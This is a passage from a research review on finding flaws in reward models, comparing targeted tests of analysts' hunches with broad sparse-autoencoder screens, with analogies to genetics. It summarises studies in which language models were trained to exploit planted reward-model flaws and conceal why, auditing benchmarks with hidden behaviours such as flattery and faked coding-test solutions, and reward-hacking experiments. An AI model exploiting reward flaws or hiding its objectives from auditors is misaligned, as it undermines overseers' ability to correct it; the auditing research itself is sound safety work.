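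The reward model gave triple spaces a bonus on conspiracy theories (+2.37 points) and a penalty on workplace emails (−3.68). If three-quarters of the prompts concerned conspiracy theories and the rest were emails, the average effect would be +0.86. With the proportions reversed, it would be −2.17. Two careful teams could therefore report opposite results for the same reward model. A claim about the flaw has to name the topic, and a retest should report each topic separately, although each added topic requires a stricter correction for multiple tests.

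### When a marker stands in for the cause

Linkage disequilibrium, the correlation between genetic variants that people inherit together, differs between populations. Marigorta and Navarro (2013), in *High Trans-ethnic Replicability of GWAS Results Implies Common Causal Variants*, collected attempts to replicate disease variants first found in Europeans. In East Asian samples, 103 of 225 attempts succeeded, compared with about 132 expected from the sample sizes. The variants that failed tended to lie where linkage disequilibrium differed most between the two populations. Many of them may have been markers that were correlated with the causal variant in Europeans but not in East Asians.

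A reward model flaw can also be mistaken for a closely related one. The preference for unsourced quotations that Wang and colleagues found probably reflected a broader preference for invented detail. Testing new prompts can't show which property the model rewards if the two still occur together in the new answers. The investigator has to separate them, for example by adding a genuine quotation to one set of answers and an invented detail without a quotation to another.

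When a model rewrites a response to change one feature, it changes others too. Even models from three different companies may share a habit such as correcting spelling. Investigators can avoid this problem when a few lines of code can make the change, as with triple spaces. Reber and colleagues note that asking for a "more helpful" answer and asking for one that is more helpful because it adds information define different attributes, so a retest that rewords the instruction may be testing a new hypothesis.

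*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a set of internal features can track a property close to the intended one. The researchers took 1,000 pieces of model-written reasoning with high rewards and 1,000 with low ones, and trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the activity of a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, as it read them. They measured how well the features separated the two groups with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they form distinct clusters. The score was 0.005 with all the features and 0.79 with only those that individually separated the groups.

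Nagilla and colleagues concluded that their features, which seem to capture good reasoning, mostly tracked whether a solution was complete. Among the high-reward solutions, 99% put a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the others, and the high-reward solutions were also much longer. A classifier given only the length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether there was a boxed answer could tell the two groups apart with an AUC of 0.70, where guessing gives 0.5. An ordinary SAE trained on general text did not separate the two groups when applied to the same 2,000 solutions.

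The word "mostly" may be too strong. A classifier that read the full text reached 0.84, and removing digits and the words that mark a final answer lowered this only to 0.83, so the groups also differed in other vocabulary. The 0.70 is uncertain by about 0.20. The study used single training runs, examined the internals of a language model rather than a reward model, and did not ablate any features. Even so, the alternative explanation is plausible enough that it is too early to call these features reasoning features. One could test this directly by cutting the endings off good solutions, adding boxed answers to unfinished ones, and checking which features respond.

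### Would a second SAE find the same feature?

A feature found by one sparse autoencoder (SAE) often wouldn't appear in another trained on the same data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. An SAE has one direction for detecting each feature and another for writing it back into the model's activity. Paulo and Belrose paired up the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if both directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

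SAEs with about 32,000 features trained on a small language model shared 42% of their features, while SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even when nine SAEs were trained on the small model, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these features had clear descriptions that predicted where they would be active, so a feature that is easy to describe may still not appear in another SAE.

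The rate depends heavily on how the SAE is trained. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They compared only one direction per feature, which is a looser test. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, compared with 56% at 128 and almost none at 256. In the same study, statistics from a single SAE predicted which features were stable with an AUC of 0.87, so investigators may get a rough answer without training a second one.

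Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing the unstable features barely affected the SAE's accuracy or the language model's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. But some reward flaws, such as penalties on "://" and bonuses for extra spaces, depend on such details, so a detail that hardly affects next-word prediction could still affect a reward model's scores considerably.

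The unstable features rarely matched individually across runs, but as a group they covered much the same region of the model's activity. A fair retest should therefore look in the second SAE for the features that are active on the same passages, rather than for one identical feature. It should then ablate them together and check whether the scores of the same answers change by a similar amount.

Combining SAEs recovers some of what a single one misses. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) compared two ways of combining eight SAEs with one large SAE that had the same total number of features. In "naive bagging", the eight differ only in their starting values. In "boosting", each new SAE learns to reproduce what the previous ones left out. Stability, measured as a feature's average similarity to its closest match in another run, was 0.63 to 0.75 for bagging and 0.58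 to 0.71 for boosting, but only 0.20 to 0.37 for the large SAE.

Bagging's stability didn't make it better at removing a bias. Gadgil and colleagues trained a classifier to identify people's professions from biographies in which gender and profession were correlated, then ablated the 20 features most associated with gender. Bagging closed 0.3% to 2.1% of the accuracy gap between this classifier and one trained on balanced data, while boosting closed 1.3% to 6.6%. Bagging probably left near-copies of the ablated features active.

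### What another reward model can show

A flaw that is absent from a second reward model may still be real in the first. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), researchers generated two similar answers to each of 1,000 prompts, one with the word "AI" and one without. Their reward model preferred the answer with "AI" 76.9% of the time and scored such answers 0.61 points higher on average. Four outside reward models more often preferred the other answer. Anyone training a chatbot with the researchers' model would still need to correct its preference for "AI".

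Agreement between reward models is good evidence of a general flaw only if the models have different origins. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma, differed in how they scored words about agency (roughly, personal achievement) and communion (roughly, closeness to others). More preference data could reduce the difference, but one set of reward models still showed a striking gap after training on more than 630,000 preferences. Two reward models built on Llama may therefore share a flaw that neither learned from its preference data.

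Shared training data can have the same effect. Three of the four newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested came from one developer, Skywork, so their agreement counts for less than that of four unrelated models. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that combining the scores of several reward models made them harder to exploit, especially when the models had been pretrained separately, but did not help where all the models made similar errors.

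### When rewriting and ablation disagree

Unlike most geneticists, an investigator can change the suspected cause directly, by rewriting an answer or ablating a feature. Both interventions separate the cause from whatever correlates with it, as long as they change only what the investigator intended. They sometimes give different results, because rewriting tests whether a property of the text affects the score by any route, while ablation tests one route inside the model.

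Sometimes a rewrite changes the score but ablating the matching feature doesn't. The concept may be spread over several features or missing from the SAE. Riggs and Brinkmann's five strongest features for web addresses explained only part of the penalty. If the rewrite had no side effects, the change in score still establishes the flaw, but the explanation is incomplete.

An ablation is harder to interpret when it changes the score but no rewrite does, as with Riggs and Brinkmann's features for films and famous people. The feature may respond to something nobody has named, or ablation may put the model into a state that no text would produce. A chatbot can exploit a reward model only through the text it writes, so a feature like this is only a possible flaw until someone finds an edit that changes the score.

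Even two rewrites can give different results. Reber and colleagues distinguish the effect of adding an attribute to answers that lack it from the effect of removing it from answers that have it, and they see no reason to expect the two to match. *RewardExplainer* requires both edits to work, which is a sensible way to avoid false alarms but could discard a real flaw. If a chatbot doesn't yet have a habit, the effect of adding it determines whether training will reward the habit.

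Investigators can also combine the interventions. If adding praise changes the score by $\Delta$ normally and by $\Delta_{\text{off}}$ when a feature is switched off in both versions, the share of the effect that depends on the feature is

$$1 - \frac{\Delta_{\text{off}}}{\Delta}$$

If praise adds 0.5 points normally and 0.2 with the feature off, the feature accounts for 60% of the bonus. A share near zero would mean that the feature accompanies praise but contributes little to the bonus, however active it is.

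### Does training exploit the flaw?

If a chatbot uses triple spaces in one answer in a million and training samples 200,000 answers, there is an 82% chance that none of those answers contains triple spaces. Training would then have no example to reinforce, however large the reward model's bonus for triple spaces.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with flaws they had planted. A language model scored answers against a list of criteria, in place of a trained reward model. The researchers added a fixed bonus whenever an answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on the combined score and tracked the original score separately.

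They tried each habit on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction task and the format in the health task, though the bonus was just as large. The researchers think these habits were too rare there for the model to discover in time, but they didn't test this.

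The timing varied widely in the other six. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the habit was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the habit was more common in successful answers.

| Task | Habit | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
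| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |

Habits that tended to accompany good answers spread sooner, probably because training for the task also strengthened them. Six runs is a small sample, but the pattern also held with smaller and larger bonuses.

How fast a habit spread after that depended on whether the model could produce it. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the required format 66% of the time and the other habits at least 95% of the time. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, regardless of the bonus size. Before training, investigators could measure how often a chatbot shows the habit, whether the habit correlates with good answers, and whether the chatbot can produce it on request.

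Exploiting a bonus for self-praise made the model worse on a health benchmark. It scored 36.1 after training, down from 42.8 before, while a model trained without any bonus scored 47.4.

A real reward model has no separate clean score to compare it with. The nearest substitute is to train a second chatbot on a corrected version of the reward model, then check whether the habit is less common and whether another has replaced it, as confidence replaced length in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues.

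If the habit never appears, the result holds only for that chatbot and that length of training. Another chatbot might start with messier spacing and pick up the habit. An investigator could instead teach a chatbot to use triple spaces in a few percent of its answers, then train it on the reward model and see whether the habit grows. That would show whether the reward model's scores can sustain the habit, but not how likely a chatbot is to develop it without being taught.

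## Which approach finds more real flaws for the same effort?

No published study appears to have compared the two approaches on the same reward model with the same budget. The closest evidence comes from tests in which researchers planted a problem in a language model for others to find, and from comparisons of SAEs with simpler methods on text data. This evidence and a rough calculation suggest that testing an analyst's best hunches finds the first flaws with the least effort, and that a broad screen is worth the effort once those hunches run out.

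### An auditing game with invented flaws

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran a contest built around reward model flaws. They made up 52 flaws, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores for answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They trained a version of the chatbot Claude 3.5 Haiku on fictional papers, memos and blog posts that described these flaws as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to conceal why. The chatbot also exploited the other five, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

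Four teams that knew none of this had up to three days to work out what was wrong with the chatbot. To succeed, a team had to explain that the chatbot was exploiting flaws in reward models and name more than 90% of those flaws.

| Team | Access | Main route to the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights, training data, SAEs | Read the SAE features that were active on one suggestive sentence | 1.5 |
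| 2 | Model weights, training data, SAEs | Collected odd behaviours through chat, then found an SAE feature active on a list of them | 31 |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, but no SAEs | Made the chatbot continue sentences about what it should not mention, then searched the data for key phrases | 10 |
| 4 | Chat only | Failed | Over 70 |

The hours measure how long a team took to find the fictional documents, which were about 450 of the 4.5 million texts it had received. Team 3 found them slightly sooner by luck, because a fictional person's name in one dataset also appeared in those documents.

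The fastest solution combined a vague hunch with an SAE screen. One researcher typed the hunch as a sentence based on the game's instructions, "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors", and read the SAE features most active on its final full stop. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one that responds to descriptions of reward model flaws.

Marks and colleagues later found that a small embedding model could have done the same job with much less compute. They used it to search the training data for texts close in meaning to that sentence, and one of the fictional documents ranked 20th. That search doesn't use the chatbot at all, so the SAE may simply have matched the topic of the sentence.

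When the search started from an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with chocolate in it, the SAE did better than the text search, which usually failed. The SAE also worked with hardly any starting point. Across 100 ordinary chats, 83 features were active more than 90% of the time on the marker that opens the chatbot's turn, and two of them concerned reward model flaws. Marks and colleagues thought to look there only after noticing one of these features, so a team without that knowledge might not have tried it.

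The contest results aren't enough to rank the methods, because each team played only once and the teams differed in size and experience. Team 4 also had neither the SAEs nor the training data, and every successful team found its answer in that data. Investigators of a real reward model wouldn't have this advantage, because its training data wouldn't contain documents describing its flaws.

In a later replication, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same fictional documents and trained it harder to keep the secret. Asking the chatbot to continue a plain text about its own strange behaviour, one of the easier ways to find the flaws, had revealed them in 11.4% of samples in the original study but almost never worked in the replication.

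An SAE still gave a clue, because one of the 20 features most active at the start of the chatbot's turn was also active wherever the chatbot exploited a flaw, for example when it added a country's population or recommended a film. This SAE was trained on the ordinary Llama model, so it had never processed the fictional documents. But in the ordinary model the feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology, so someone who looked it up would probably have dismissed it. The researchers already knew the secret and ran no contest, so they couldn't tell whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know it.

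### What larger tests with planted behaviours found

Language-model agents can repeat a search many times, which human teams can't. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a hidden preference for Russia's interests. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could write up to 25,000 tokens per run and then had to list ten suspicions. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right.

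With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it often didn't, and success stayed at about 35%. Breadth clearly helped, but it came from varied prompts and needed no access to the target model's internals. The helper's work was in addition to the agent's 25,000 tokens, so the budgets were only partly equal.

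SAEs added little overall, but they helped with one planted behaviour, a bias against AI regulation. On one version of that model, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes. In another case, the SAE pointed to competitive programming, which is close to the planted habit of faking solutions to coding tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the habit.

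No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the strongest training against confessing. The scoring also did not count false alarms, so a run could succeed even if nine of its ten suspicions were wrong.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), researchers tested an automated search by telling a language model to apply a bias when judging loan applications and keep it out of its written reasoning. The search found 34 of 40 such biases and got the direction right each time. It also correctly excluded all 40 biases that the model had disclosed in its reasoning. With 40 trials, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. A bias the model is told to apply may also be stronger and more consistent than one that arises by accident.

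A similar contest on a reward model would be easy to set up. One group could plant 20 biases by adjusting the scores, as Wang and colleagues did. Two other groups could then search for the same number of hours, one by testing hunches and the other by running a broad screen.

### SAEs against simpler methods

Several studies have compared SAEs with language models as sources of hypotheses about text. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025), Movva, Peng and colleagues looked for properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. Their method, HypotheSAEs, trains an SAE on embeddings of the texts, selects the features that predict the outcome, and has a language model describe each one.

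On real datasets, HypotheSAEs produced about twice as many significant findings as the methods it was compared with, and used a tenth to a hundredth of the computing that recent methods based on language models needed. On artificial datasets with known answers, its F1 score was at least 0.06 higher. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a method's proposals that are right with the share of the true answers it finds.

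Movva and colleagues found a similar gap in the human preference data that reward models learn from. They compared their SAE screen with Inverse Constitutional AI, which uses a language model to write the principles. They took each method's ten best candidates from each of five datasets. Of the SAE's 50 candidates, 43 significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the language model's 50.

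When one regression included both sets, 34 from one and 21 from the other remained significant, so each method had found patterns that the other missed. The language model proposed broader principles, such as answering the question directly, but missed the public's strong dislike of refusals, which was later found to make a reward model unsafe. On one dataset, however, eight of the language model's ten principles remained significant in the joint regression, compared with only four of the SAE's features.

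*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also found that having a language model write the hypotheses cost two to eight times as much as using an SAE, and that the SAE's hypotheses tended to be more specific.

These results favour SAEs, but they come from the developers of SAE methods, and two of the three studies share authors. The counts of significant findings also include any pattern that predicts an outcome, whether or not it causes the outcome or is undesirable.

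The only reported attempt on an actual reward model, however, favored having a language model propose flaws. Wang and colleagues wrote that their first experiments with SAE features that raise the reward were "not as fruitful," but they gave no figures and still consider the SAE approach viable.

The kind of SAE may explain the difference. HypotheSAEs and the screen of preference data applied SAEs to embeddings of whole texts. The preference screen used only 32 features, and an investigator can read 32 descriptions in a few minutes. SAEs for a reward model's internal activity have tens of thousands of features, many of which respond to fragments of words.

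In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues offer another way to reconcile the good and bad results. They argue that SAEs are powerful for discovering unknown concepts even if they are less effective for acting on known ones. An analyst who suspects that a reward model penalizes hedging can measure the penalty directly with a set of edited pairs, and an SAE adds little. When the analyst doesn't know what to look for, an SAE's features at least supply candidates.

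The evidence on whether SAEs help with reward models is mixed. Fein and colleagues removed the penalty on hedging without an SAE, but Sun and colleagues did far less damage when they used SAE features to reduce a formatting bias than when they reduced it without them. The auditing game is also inconclusive, because a plain text search would have led to the same discovery.

A feature's description may also tell an investigator too little. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collects odd behaviours that language models show without anyone planting them. In one, Gemma misread the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in one of 30.

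Karvonen and colleagues then asked another language model to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. The model did no better with SAE features, or with two other tools that describe internal activity, than with the conversation alone. The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour but almost never linked them. However, the study used the tools only to read the activity. A screen of a reward model can also switch features off, which tests the link directly.

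### A simple model of the yield

A small calculation shows what the comparison depends on. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose an analyst tests $N$ hunches, each with a probability $\pi$ of naming a real flaw, using a test with power $P$. A screen finds $D$ real drivers, a share $q$ of them are undesirable, and each flaw is spread over $s$ features. The expected number of flaws is

$$\text{hunches: } N\pi P \qquad\qquad \text{screen: } \frac{D\,q}{s}$$

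Twenty hunches with $\pi = 0.3$ and $P = 0.9$ give 5.4 flaws on average. A screen that finds 24 real drivers, as in the earlier Bonferroni example, gives six undesirable features if a quarter of the drivers are undesirable. Those six features count as six flaws if each is a separate flaw, but as only two if each flaw is spread over three features.

The methods also take different amounts of work. Suppose testing a hunch takes one hour, while the screen takes 20 hours to set up, half an hour to read and interpret each of its 24 hits, and one hour to test each of the six that look undesirable. The screen then takes 38 hours in total. The table also includes a second batch of hunches, assuming the analyst has used up the best ideas and $\pi$ has fallen to 0.05.

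| Method | Hours | Flaws found | Flaws per 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 hunches | 20 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Next 20 hunches | 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Screen, one feature per flaw | 38 | 6 | 1.6 |
| Screen, three features per flaw | 38 | 2 | 0.5 |

With these numbers, the analyst should start by testing hunches. After the first 20 hunches, the screen is better if each flaw has its own feature, and about as good as testing more hunches if flaws are split across features. Splitting may do more harm than the table shows, because each part of a split flaw has a smaller effect and is easier to miss.

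The screen's figures also assume that none of its flaws are already known. If testing the first hunches had already found half of them, the screen would add either three new flaws or one, a rate of 0.8 or 0.3 per 10 hours. The lower rate is worse than that of continuing to test poor hunches.

Other plausible numbers change which approach finds more flaws per hour. If one hunch in seven is right, as with the formatting habits that Wang and colleagues tested, testing the first 20 hunches finds 2.6 flaws, or 1.3 per 10 hours, and the screen with unsplit flaws is ahead from the start. The screen is also ahead if someone has already trained a good SAE and the set-up takes no time, since it then finds 3.3 flaws per 10 hours. If only a tenth of drivers are undesirable, the screen finds 0.7 flaws per 10 hours.

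The time needed to read a hit is also very uncertain. The fastest researcher in the auditing game spent less than half a minute on each feature, but was looking for anything suspicious. Riggs and Brinkmann spent a couple of hours trying to explain a gap in their results and failed. Language models can take over some of this work. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of fully investigating one odd behaviour, with 5 to 15 edits, at $1 to $2, so investigating 24 hits would cost less than $50.

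Automation helps most in searches with a low success rate. Wang and colleagues went through about 6,400 hypotheses to confirm ten, more than any analyst could check by hand. Even with automation, the main cost was calls to the language model that judged whether people would want each attribute, and that cost limited the study to one family of reward models.

### Where the genetic analogy holds and where it fails

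The same formula shows why candidate-gene studies failed. Suppose, generously, that one candidate in 1,000 mattered. At the 6% power of a typical study, testing 20 candidates would give 0.0012 real findings and about one false one by chance. Raising the power to 90% would increase the real findings only to 0.018. If the power stayed at 6% but each candidate had a 0.3 probability of mattering, there would be 0.36 real findings. Poor guesses therefore reduced the real findings more than small samples did.

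The lesson for reward models therefore depends mostly on how good analysts' hunches are. One in seven is a crude estimate, but it is more than 100 times as high as one in 1,000. Reward models also differ from genomes in four ways that affect the choice.

**Testing hunches first works better when effects are large.** Padding a correct answer changed its odds of winning far more than the strongest genetic variant changes the odds of depression, so a few hundred pairs of answers are enough to test a hunch about an effect that large. The candidate genes that held up in the first genome-wide screens also tended to have large effects.

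**Easy-to-generate data favours screens.** Geneticists needed years and international consortia to collect the five-times-larger samples that a genome-wide threshold requires, whereas an investigator can have a language model write five times as many answers. The main statistical argument against testing everything is therefore much weaker for reward models. Extra data also helps when testing hunches, but it is less necessary there.

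**The lack of a fixed list to test counts against screens.** Genome researchers all work from nearly the same list of common variants, most of which a chip covers, but there is no such list for reward models. When Movva and colleagues increased their SAE from 32 features to 128 on one dataset, the number of distinct patterns rose from 24 to 72, and even the longer list is incomplete.

This makes a screen's negative result weaker evidence that a flaw is absent. A geneticist with a hunch about a common variant can look it up in a published screen, and if the sample was large and the screen found no effect, the hunch is probably wrong. An analyst who suspects that triple spaces affect a reward model's scores can't do the same if the screen has no feature for them. Language models and people with hunches can go beyond any list of features, because they can describe answers that don't exist yet.

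**The need to judge each driver also counts against screens.** In genetics, any variant that affects a disease is a discovery. Most reward drivers are things people want, so an analyst has to pick the flaws out of a screen's hits. In the invented example, this cut 24 discoveries to six. An analyst with a hunch has usually decided that the property is bad before testing it. That judgment can be partly wrong, as with lists, where people turned out to share much of the reward models' preference.

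Three of the four differences favour testing hunches first, so the success of genome-wide screens is weak evidence that broad screens will also find more flaws in reward models for the same effort. The analogy holds better for flaws that nobody suspects. Most of the robust disease associations in the early genome-wide studies were in parts of the genome that no one had proposed, but nobody has measured what share of reward-model flaws are similarly unexpected. About half of the ten flaws that Wang and colleagues confirmed were hard to match to a known flaw, but that result comes from one search of one model.

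### Letting a screen propose and targeted tests confirm

An investigator can also combine the approaches by using a screen to find leads and then testing each lead as they would a hunch. Geneticists do this in genome-wide studies when they retest the strongest signals in new people.

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) tested this kind of design on artificial datasets about shoppers, students, patients and others. The researchers planted 351 effects in 15 datasets, each with 53 to 65 variables and at least a million rows. Many effects were complicated, such as those that held only above a threshold or for one group of people. To get credit, a method had to state the effect's direction, conditions and approximate size.

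| Method | Share of proposals correct | Share of planted effects found |
|---|---|---|
| Screen of correlations | 0% | 1% |
| Language model that can't test its proposals | 18% | 33% |
| Language model given a statistical ranking of the variables | 20% | 40% |
| General coding agent (Claude Code) | 31% | 39% |
| Language model that proposes, checks and refines | 47% | 51% |

In each round of the last method, a language model proposes several directions, and a quick calculation on a sample picks the one that best explains the outcome. The model then studies that direction in the full data to find where its effect holds and how large that effect is. The method subtracts what it has explained from the outcome before the next round. It still found more of the planted effects than any other method when every method could submit the same number of proposals, up to 25 per dataset.

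The screen's near-zero result is partly due to the scoring, because a correlation doesn't include the conditions under which an effect holds. The test may also have favoured language models, since one Claude model invented the planted effects and another searched for them. Even so, removing parts of the method showed which steps helped most. The F1 score fell from 0.49 to 0.15 without the refining step, and to 0.38 without the quick check. Of the 172 effects that the full method missed, 119 (69%) involved a variable it had picked out but described wrongly.

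Investigators of language models have had the same difficulty. The agents in *AuditBench* sometimes had the right clue but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Riggs and Brinkmann never found a way to exploit their features for film titles. A screen can shorten the search for leads, but turning a lead into a correct description is much of the work.

For a reward model, a two-stage search could go as follows:

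1. Collect leads from an SAE screen with a lenient threshold, from a language model that reads scored answers, and from analysts' own lists.
2. Have a computer retest the SAE features on new answers before anyone reads them.
3. Describe the surviving features in words and discard those that people would want to affect the score.
4. Edit answers to new prompts to add each remaining attribute, then measure the effect on the reward model's score and on a judge's preference. Correct for the number of attributes tested.

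The order of steps 2 and 3 matters because computing takes less effort than reading. In the earlier example, a screen of 32,000 features with no correction gave 1,645 hits, which would take more than 800 hours to read at half an hour each. Two automatic retests would cut the hits to about 35, 31 of them real, and the reading time to under 18 hours. The Bonferroni screen found 24 real drivers with nearly as much data, so the lenient screen with retests finds more for a few extra hours of reading.

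Subtracting known effects could help too. In the artificial tables, leaving out that step increased duplicate findings by 69%. Movva and colleagues similarly hold length constant, because otherwise features that mostly reflect length appear. After confirming that a reward model favours long answers, an investigator could remove the part of each score that length predicts and screen what is left.

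The design's main weakness is that the second stage can test only what the first stage proposes. Wang and colleagues guessed wrongly about spelling mistakes and doubled words before they found the flaw involving triple spaces, so a design that tested only the first leads would have missed it. This is a reason to draw on several sources of leads in step 1 and to let a language model try variations on the leads that fail.
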